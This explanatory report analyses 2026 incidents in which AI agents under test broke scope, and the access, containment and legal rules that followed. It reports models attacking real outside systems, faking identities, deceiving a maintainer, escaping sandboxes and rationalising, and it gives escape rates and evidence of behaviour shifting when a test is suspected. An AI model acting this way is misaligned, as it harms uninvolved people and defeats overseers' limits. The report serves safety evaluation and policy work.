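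An agent that goes outside the scope of its test can demonstrate an ability and invalidate its score in the same run. While Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to be attacking a fictional company, it published a package on PyPI and entered a security vendor's live database. This is good evidence that it can do such things but no evidence that it could solve the exercise, so the tester should record the break-in separately and not count it as a success.

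Ability and tendency are also easy to confuse when nothing goes wrong. In the 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran for AISI, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 attempted delivery in 1% of runs, and when it held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The two rates are almost the same, but GPT-5.5's could rise if the attack became easier.

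| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A solvable task in a sealed sandbox, without safeguards | Whether the model has the skill | Whether it would respect a limit on a real network |
| A simulated scenario with a tempting route out of scope | How often it takes that route in the simulation | What it would do if it thought the people were real |
| The transcript of a real incident | That the model can act this way, and did | How often it would |
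| The released version on ordinary tasks | What users are likely to see | What the model could do if someone removed the safeguards |

### Anthropic's change of view

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, saying Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of that account. It still blamed the open connection, but also found biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said.

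Clearer evidence that its target is real should stop an agent that has made an honest mistake, but if the agent is looking for reasons to continue, the evidence may change what it writes more than what it does. Anthropic used five methods to distinguish these two cases, and applied them mainly to the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

### Reading the models' reasoning

Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning never fit the July account very well. The model wrote that the website and its users were real, but it treated them as part of the exercise because it could reach the site from its workstation and the company's name matched.

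Mythos 5 usually wrote that the internet around it was simulated. At one point it noticed that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups looked real, and wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation and carried on. In five other places it saw signs of a real network and noted that its next step would work either way, although none of these steps was itself harmful.

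A model's written reasoning is the easiest of these sources to interpret, but models don't write down everything that affects their choices. It had also misled Anthropic in July.

### Showing the evidence out of context

Anthropic next showed each tool result from the incident, in isolation, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only three of its actions, or about 1%. It described the evidence as simulated in 72% and did not address the question in the other 27%.

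The same comparison for the internal research model covered only the period when it was investigating whether its internet was real. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% for the model itself.

These gaps show that the models could recognise a real system, but they make the bias look larger than it was. Unlike the agents, the fresh copies were asked a direct question and hadn't seen the prompt in which Anthropic wrongly said there was no internet access. A model that trusted that prompt had some reason to doubt signs that the system was real.

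### Asking follow-up questions

Anthropic asked about the agents' beliefs directly by cutting each transcript off at many points, inserting a question from a person and recording the model's answer. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to uploading its package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. The false prompt was there throughout, so it can't explain the fall.

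The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or reduced its actions.

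In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it was dealing with a real company, and in 75% it said it had authorisation. When asked who had granted it and whether it covered a live system, the model admitted every time that it had none. The research model was also fairly candid. When asked whether it had treated the evidence unfairly, it admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% it changed its conclusion and said the environment was real.

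A concession like this is hard to weigh, because the model can infer from a pointed question what the questioner suspects and may simply agree.

### Rerunning edited transcripts

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the model acts differently. Anthropic edited the transcripts at chosen points and let the models continue, while another model simulated the tools' replies.

In reruns, Anthropic added details such as genuine security certificates when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its PyPI plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. It abandoned the planned upload only when a line in a tool's output stated outright that the host was on the public internet and not a copy. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package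 in 22% of reruns.

Reminders of the scope also lost much of their effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a message limiting it to the named systems was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the same message came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied. A scope statement at the start of a run of 1,900 actions may therefore have less effect than it does in a short test.

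Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Any contact with the real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

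The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. That is enough to show that the notice made a large difference, but too few to say much about the two-point change above it. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof didn't matter. Its failure was that it rarely questioned whether it was allowed to attack. It did so unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

The research model rarely repeated the apparent good judgement it had shown when it recognised a real company and ended its attack. When Anthropic reran that moment for up to ten actions, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop.

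But the same model gave up readily when Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun with this instruction, the model quit within four turns of its target shutting down.

All these reruns start partway through a transcript, after the model has made some of its choices. They are good evidence about which changes affect its behaviour, but the percentages are not estimates of how often a new run would go wrong.

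### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for beliefs they had not written down. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns this activity into a short text description. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the description suggested that the environment was real.

The tool also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic suggests that a description such as "building a justification" may only restate the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The tool can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak and inconclusive on its own, and the evidence can't support a claim that Mythos 5 knew the truth and hid it.

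### How well the two explanations fit

Anthropic's two accounts partly explain different things. The open connection explains how agents could reach outsiders, while biased reasoning and recklessness concern what the agents did with that connection.

The case for misalignment is strongest for Mythos 5, because evidence that changed what it said mostly didn't change what it did. The explicit line that stopped the planned upload shows that its beliefs still mattered somewhat. Recklessness explains Opus 4.7's behavior better than a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. Irregular's argument that most leading models could have broken into the same site is about ability, not about whether a model should have asked for permission.

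Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that a model had goals beyond its task or tried to hide what it did. Anthropic used a language model to classify most of the results and could not check every label by hand. It considers comparisons between conditions more reliable than any single rate.

Anthropic was also investigating its own products. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis, and it agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to Anthropic's staff and a wider set of transcripts. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

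### Repeating the incidents in simulation

A few transcripts can't show how often a model behaves badly, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them from the start. In one scenario, a model could solve a hacking task only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Another scenario used ordinary coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox.

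| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic reports 150 runs for the hacking task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the comparison, did much better than Mythos 5 on that task but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Newer models did clearly better than older ones on the coding tasks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to attempt an escape, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

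A third scenario copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face, with deliberately easy exploits. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

These figures don't establish how the models would behave on real systems. In every severely harmful run of the hacking task, the model indicated that at least part of the situation was fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, for example, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. These models were right that nobody would be hurt. Some might have stopped if a real person had been at risk, in which case the simulation overstates the danger. The program running the scenarios also actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use.

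A model's statement that it is in a simulation is a weak reason to discount its misconduct, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that such statements appeared in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work was real. They recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that the situation is not real.

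### What AISI learned from its own incident

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so a false claim about the connection can't explain their behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities in the test "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the incident on 23 October.

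Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack on the software maintainer, adding from 0 to 16 statements about the maintainer being a real, uninvolved person. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels in that range. Separately, they asked each model whether an attack would do harm.

Mythos 5 needed about four added statements before it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack however many were added. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would hurt real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

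A model may correctly answer a question about a harmful action and still take that action during a long task. Testers who rely on interviews or multiple-choice questions to measure a model's values could miss this.

The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the target had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was the intended solution.

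Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the arguments supported continuing the task, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact a real person. A model that concluded the maintainer was real had plenty of good arguments available and little need for bad ones.

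### Why newer models did better

In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code far more often than the Anthropic models released after it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the difference comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

Anthropic had presented evidence for the training explanation in September. It had built some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them. Staff found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it even though its alignment results were slightly worse. The company now says leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

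In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a larger set of such tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy trained on the larger set about 2.8. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

Biased reasoning can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct, because Opus 4.6 scored worse on this scale but took severely harmful actions in the simulated hacking task about a quarter as often as Mythos 5. A more capable model may get further with the same bad reasoning.

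Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI say they can't confidently credit the newer models' lower rates to better alignment, because those models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. In the replays of the incident, this suspicion generally led models not to attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs.

Anthropic's training experiment doesn't remove this doubt. It is good evidence that the extra tasks changed the scores, but those tasks could have worked partly by teaching the model to recognise impossible tasks as tests. Comparing the old and new models only in runs without signs of suspicion would help somewhat, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

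### From tests without safeguards to released models

A test without safeguards measures the model underlying a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is generally available and has stronger limits on hacking and biology, while Mythos is available to vetted organisations and has looser limits. A result from the unfiltered model is therefore closer to what a Mythos customer might see than a Fable customer, though Mythos still has some safeguards.

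For Fable, the tester has to estimate how often the model would attempt something harmful and how often a safeguard would stop it. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked its first three incidents, but they look for hacking, and it is unclear how many of the sandbox escapes in ordinary coding tasks they would catch.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs in Anthropic's coding scenario, which gives some reason for doubt. But unlike most users' tasks, those could not be completed without leaving the sandbox. Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe, and had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment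 of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The best evidence about a released version comes from running that version, with its real instructions and filters, on the kind of work its users do. Testers should report the harmful actions a model attempts separately from those that get past the safeguards. If a model attempts something harmful in 20 of 10,000 runs and a filter stops 19 of the attempts, users see one failure. The number of attempts still matters because a developer can change the filter in an afternoon, and without it users would see all 20.

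## Rules for granting, limiting and withdrawing access

After the July incidents, Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI each published new rules on when an agent under test may reach the internet. Under all three, a test now starts without internet access, and someone must justify any exception.

| Organisation | Starting point | Exceptions | Tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No outside connection except to the model's API | Anthropic and the tester judge whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave their scope | Hacking tests of unreleased models with reduced safeguards |
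| AISI | No internet access by default | Staff actively justify the access | AISI's own cyber tests |
| OpenAI | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work | A cache of web content, where a specific workflow needs it | OpenAI's own training and testing |

### What an exception has to show

Anthropic's practices make an exception for some evaluations that need the internet, depending on whether the people running them could "reliably" catch and stop an agent that misused it. Anthropic puts no figure on "reliably", but the figure matters when several runs need to be caught. Ten of AISI's 122 runs in July went out of scope. A monitor with an independent 95% chance of catching each of those ten would still have had a 40% chance of missing at least one. To reduce that to 5%, it would have needed about a 99.5% chance of catching each run.

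AISI's incident report says that staff must now justify internet access instead of treating it as a default, but does not say what would be a good enough reason. It adds that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", so a justification that relies on the model's good behaviour would presumably fail. By 1 October, AISI had also changed how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

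OpenAI leaves less to judgement, because its staff can approve live pages only for work that is not high-risk. Much then depends on what the company counts as high-risk.

A rule that removes access is safer than one that relies on monitoring. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on the Hugging Face attack, found that outside harm became less likely when an organisation blocked several of the steps required for an attack. Monitoring shortened the time an agent stayed active but did not remove its access. Simulation results depend on the probabilities the designers choose, and the paper presents its finding as practical advice, not a forecast.

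The rules also differ in what they leave out. Anthropic says it follows its practices internally too, but they concern hacking tests. They would not have covered the test of ordinary web tasks in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. In October, Anthropic suspended live access for all its internal evaluations, including those the practices did not cover.

OpenAI's restrictions apply to its own research environment. For outside testers, OpenAI promised in August to review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how it sets stop conditions. In September it published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for OpenAI to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

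### Safety frameworks and government guidance

A developer's safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The internal group that oversees it, the Safety Advisory Group, is part of the process that reviewed OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face attack. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxed containment during research as the first of several layers of protection, before controls on internal use and public release. This approach treats testing as a source of risk as well as a way to measure it.

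The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. The expectation covers how much of a model the evaluators can use and inspect. A developer could meet it and still have to decide what the model itself may access during the test.

Government guidance published since the incidents deals with that decision more directly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. The practices cover technical controls, monitoring, shutdown and notifying the people affected. The agencies define an incident as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's explicit or implicit limits. AISI's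 instructions had not forbidden agents to contact strangers, but the fake reviewers would probably still count as an incident because the definition includes implicit limits.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells people who authorise tests with real access to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also tells them to limit those permissions, issue short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

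An international network of government AI institutes has written guidance for outside evaluators that covers the process from choosing an evaluation to running it. NAAIMES (2026) lists capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, among the subjects on which it adds to existing US guidance. Elicitation often requires better tools and more freedom, so evaluators who follow this advice have to reconcile it with the new limits on access.

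Neither the US practices nor Anthropic's list is legally binding. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to mandate requirements, although agreed practices could later inform formal standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, however, asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

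### The questions in order

The rules and incidents suggest seven questions for a tester to answer before granting access, from whether access is needed to what happens if something goes wrong.

| Question | Published rule behind it | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim need live access? | AISI requires a justification for internet access | The justification should name the claim that an offline test could not support |
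| Would less access do? | OpenAI allows only approved destinations, and the Australian guidance limits permissions | Nothing further |
| Who could be harmed, and have they agreed? | The Australian guidance asks how agents could misuse access | The need for agreement |
| Can a forbidden act be stopped before it takes effect? | Anthropic asks whether testers can reliably detect and halt a run | The stricter demand to stop each act in time |
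| Can it be undone? | None of the rules above | The whole question |
| Is the isolation stronger than the ability expected? | Anthropic has the model attack its sandbox before the test | The comparison with expected ability |
| Who must end the run? | OpenAI expects its teams to pause if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | A named person on duty for every live run |

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a tester who finds that her claim doesn't need live access can build an offline test and go straight to the questions about isolation and stopping. It also keeps testers from deciding on live access because the sandbox is strong, before they have checked whether the test needs it.

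The questions about agreement and reversibility are inferred mainly from comparing the incidents with Lin and colleagues' test on a university network. The answers differ between actions, so a tester can permit actions one at a time instead of granting access to "the internet" as a whole.

### The questions applied to AISI's July test

According to legal news service Out-Law's account of AISI's technical report, internet access was a "deliberate part" of the test. But the institute also gave such access as standard practice, so it did not need to justify the access separately for this exercise.

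The exercise compared a new cyber range with an established one. AISI could have made that comparison offline by giving agents the same preinstalled tools on both ranges. The result might have been misleading if one range depended more on unusual software, but a few trial runs could have shown which tools agents asked for. Live access was easier to justify if AISI also wanted to claim that the scores reflected what a capable human attacker could do. AISI would have had to choose between these purposes if it had asked which claim the test was meant to support, and staying offline was probably the right choice for the comparison alone.

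Testing even the broader claim required only downloads. A list of permitted websites would not have limited agents to downloading, because GitHub lets users both download tools and contact the people who maintain them. AISI could have copied tools into an internal store and had staff add others on request. That would have slowed some runs, but it would have prevented the agents from reaching the maintainer.

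A list of possible victims would have strengthened the case for these limits. With an open connection, agents could reach software maintainers, other GitHub users and any company offering free accounts. AISI found that the agents also sent people files through an online transfer service during the test. AISI could not have asked everyone the agents could reach for consent, but it could have put an imitation code-hosting site inside the range.

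The question about stopping a forbidden act would have ruled out open access. With only general security monitoring, AISI could not have met Anthropic's later condition, let alone stopped a message before someone read it.

AISI could have separated the downloads it wanted from the messages it did not want by asking which actions could be undone, since it could delete the downloads along with the virtual machine. If AISI had still wanted agents to create accounts or contact people, a staff member should have approved the action each time.

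AISI was already using virtual machines, so a tester who asked only whether the sandbox was strong enough would probably have approved the test.

AISI also had people with the authority to end the runs, but they lacked an earlier reason to act. A rule requiring someone to stop a run at the first new outside account or message would have given them one, provided that a monitor could detect these actions. The maintainer might then never have received the malicious proposal.

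### When permission should lapse

AISI had carried over its acceptance of open access from earlier models. Approval should instead apply to a particular model and configuration, and expire when either changes. This recommendation is an inference from AISI's account. Renewing approval would add some work to every release, but far less than building a new test, since most answers would stay the same.

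News of incidents elsewhere should also prompt a review of the access decision. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, and AISI started its test four days later. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics found it obvious, particularly after the OpenAI incident, that the models should not have had open internet access. The cases were not identical, but both raised the question of what a persistent agent would do once it had a connection, and a four-day review would have taken little time compared with the two months that followed.

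Withdrawing access works best when staff can do it quickly. A login that expires after each run limits what an agent can leave for the next run. By rehearsing a shutdown, operators can check whether they are able to find every copy of a test, which took OpenAI days to do in July.

Restoring access requires a separate decision. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they resume an agent's activity. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after repairing a single service, but it did more before its later restart. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI then resumed training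 with stronger defences.

Those findings are a good reason to attack a rebuilt environment before trusting it. They also show why an organisation should not restore access just because it has finished its planned repairs, since the attacks may reveal other problems. It is unclear how long the new defences will last against stronger models.

### Whether tighter access hides dangerous abilities

A restricted test can miss an ability that a real attacker would use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes success on a task as setting a lower bound on a model's ability. Removing internet access may leave that bound further below what the model can do.

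Testers can still save live access for the cases that need it. An agent that succeeds offline has shown that it has the skill, so the tester can stop there. Testers need to ask whether more access would have helped only when an agent fails. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, so more access could not have raised its score on that task. As models improve, offline tests will be enough in more cases, although testers will also want to set harder tasks.

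After a failure, the tester can find out what stopped the agent. If it lacked a manual or a program, she can add that to the sandbox and run the task again. If it needed a reply from a real service, she can ask the service's owner for a test account. She would then grant live access to strangers' systems only when neither approach gives a useful answer.

Some uncertainty will remain. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* recommends reporting an evaluation's containment assumptions along with its results. A reader of the freight company test could then see that the agent failed without web access but might have succeeded with it. The developer can handle this uncertainty by keeping its safeguards in place as if the model had the ability. That may inconvenience legitimate users, but it does not put an uninvolved company at risk to improve a measurement.

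The objection is stronger when the claim is about an outsider's response, such as a real cloud provider's fraud checks. The rules still allow such a test if the provider agrees to it.

### The burden on outside testers

Smaller evaluators may struggle to meet the new requirements. Anthropic's checks before each run, its supervised attack on the sandbox and its continuous monitoring all take staff time. Irregular typically has only two or three days to run its tests before a release.

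Proving that a monitor is reliable would take longer still. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99.5% of violations, a tester would have to run about 600 independent trial violations, and the monitor would have to catch every one. Many of those trials would have to resemble attacks nobody has seen yet. If Anthropic applied its condition this strictly, few independent testers could qualify for internet access on their own.

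Even AISI, a well-supported government institute, needed about two months to resume most of its evaluations, and it described this as only the first phase. A university group or a small company would have fewer engineers and no intelligence agency to help.

The burden on testers depends on how much access they ask for. For an offline test, a simple rule against any outside connection can replace much of the monitoring. Requirements that rise with the level of access also give testers a reason to ask for less.

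Shared tools and guidance can lower the cost further. Irregular plans a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely. The British defence and security think tank RUSI set up a taskforce on outside access to advanced models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which describes the taskforce, argues that developers and evaluators must both be equipped to reduce the risks if evaluations are to take place at scale. RUSI (2026) drew on 39 experts to develop a matrix that matches kinds of access to their risks. It mainly covers evaluators' access to models, but the same approach would suit models' access to the world. A tester could look up the level of access she needs and see which protections it requires.

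Developers could also lend testers a prepared sandbox and monitor. This would be quicker than having each tester build its own, and Anthropic already has a blocking classifier for its internal tests. However, a flaw in the shared environment would affect everyone who used it, as the open connection at Irregular affected tests for four developers.

### Whether developers will end up testing themselves

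If only developers can afford a safe enough environment, they may come to do most of the testing. Outside testers are already in a weak position. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not receive new models from either company.

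That episode had a political cause. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI and had reversed the request by 11 October. Stricter containment rules could increase this dependence, though they did not create it. A developer that decides whether a tester's environment is safe enough also gains a respectable reason to refuse a test it does not want.

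One remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees. It says that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the proposal, since it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the dates support its point. OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for each other during training in May, and the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release.

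Embedded evaluators could use the developer's sandbox and monitors, so they would have less to build themselves. They could also ask to see the reasons for an exception before a run begins. But the developer would still choose whom to admit and what to show them. OpenAI, for example, set the period that METR and Redwood Research could investigate and excluded its own response from their review. Embedded evaluators would need to agree with the developer in advance on which runs they may inspect and what they may publish.

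The incidents give little reason to think that testing by developers alone would protect outsiders better. OpenAI's own staff ran its test in its own environment, and its agents did far more damage than AISI's. Outside testers have also failed, but AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its first alert and disclosed the incident a week later. It also released some of its prompts, so other testers could see which instructions had been missing. At that point, OpenAI and Anthropic had not released any prompts from their tests.

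## Consent, notice and the law when a test reaches outsiders

Only the owner of a computer can give testers permission to enter it, however strict the testers' own rules are. Human security testers get this permission in writing before they start, in a document called the rules of engagement. NIST published a template for this document in 2008. In it, the two sides record which systems the testers may attack, which are off limits, whom to call, and when to halt the test, and then both sign.

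Signed permission to test covers only the systems the signer controls. A company can let a tester attack its own mail server, but not its web host's computers. Some companies publish standing permission for anyone to look for flaws in their systems, usually with limits, but an agent that comes across a website can't assume its owner has done so.

OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own test machines but not on Hugging Face. The models "were told to hack", as the broadcaster KQED put it, but not to break into another company's servers. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI could let AISI switch off their classifiers, but they could not consent for the people the agents encountered on GitHub.

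### US law and the problem of intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Hugging Face had not authorised the access, so the difficult question is intent. As of August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

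These three lawyers think a prosecutor could use a part of the CFAA that covers recklessness. They argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and runs it with a connection to outside networks. But that part of the law applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result, so a prosecutor would also have to prove that OpenAI intended the entry.

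The cited precedents don't quite settle this. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. In 2021, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send its update, whereas OpenAI did not choose to send its agents to Hugging Face.

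Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes cases by how far a person directed the agent:

- If the user told the agent to hack the victim, the agent is a tool and the user's intent is clear.
- If the user gave a broad instruction, a court might ask whether the break-in was a foreseeable result.
- If neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated the break-in, criminal intent is much harder to prove.

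The law firm adds that earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the legal analysis of an attack that seemed unexpected. A company can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

On this analysis, OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic, because its staff had seen warning signs in May and June, while Anthropic believed its tests were offline. AISI knew its agents were online but says it did not expect them to target real people.

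Criminal charges look unlikely. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that legal experts told the Associated Press a criminal case would face an extremely high burden. However, in a June 2026 executive order, President Trump directed the attorney general to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

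The CFAA also lets victims sue, and courts have begun to apply it to agents in these suits. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped from Amazon accounts with the account holders' consent. The court granted a preliminary injunction, partly because Amazon had expressly withdrawn its own permission. A customer can't consent on Amazon's behalf, and the same principle applies in a security test. The injunction was on hold pending an appeal when Alston & Bird wrote about it in July.

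A victim could instead sue for negligence, which does not require intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the victim would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this becomes easier to argue as such incidents become more common. After July 2026, a tester would struggle to claim that an agent's attack on a stranger was unforeseeable.

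### UK law

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access to a computer is unauthorised if a person has no right to control that access and no consent from someone who has that right. The basic offence, in section 1, also requires the person to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) therefore identifies a possible gap in the law where someone releases a harmful system through negligence or recklessness. Section 3 of the Act covers recklessness about damage, but only if the person knows that the act causing it is unauthorised.

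Some of the conduct in AISI's test might not count as unauthorised access. Anyone can open a GitHub account and propose a change to a public project. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, but breaking a website's terms is not automatically a crime. The agent's brief access to a user's isolated environment is closer to what the Act covers, although a prosecutor would again have to show that a person at AISI had the necessary intent and knowledge.

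### Lawsuits and investigations

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a statute in effect since January. The statute bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

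The statute removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. The computer crime law applies only if OpenAI acted knowingly, and the company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue, because it doesn't own the systems that the agents entered.

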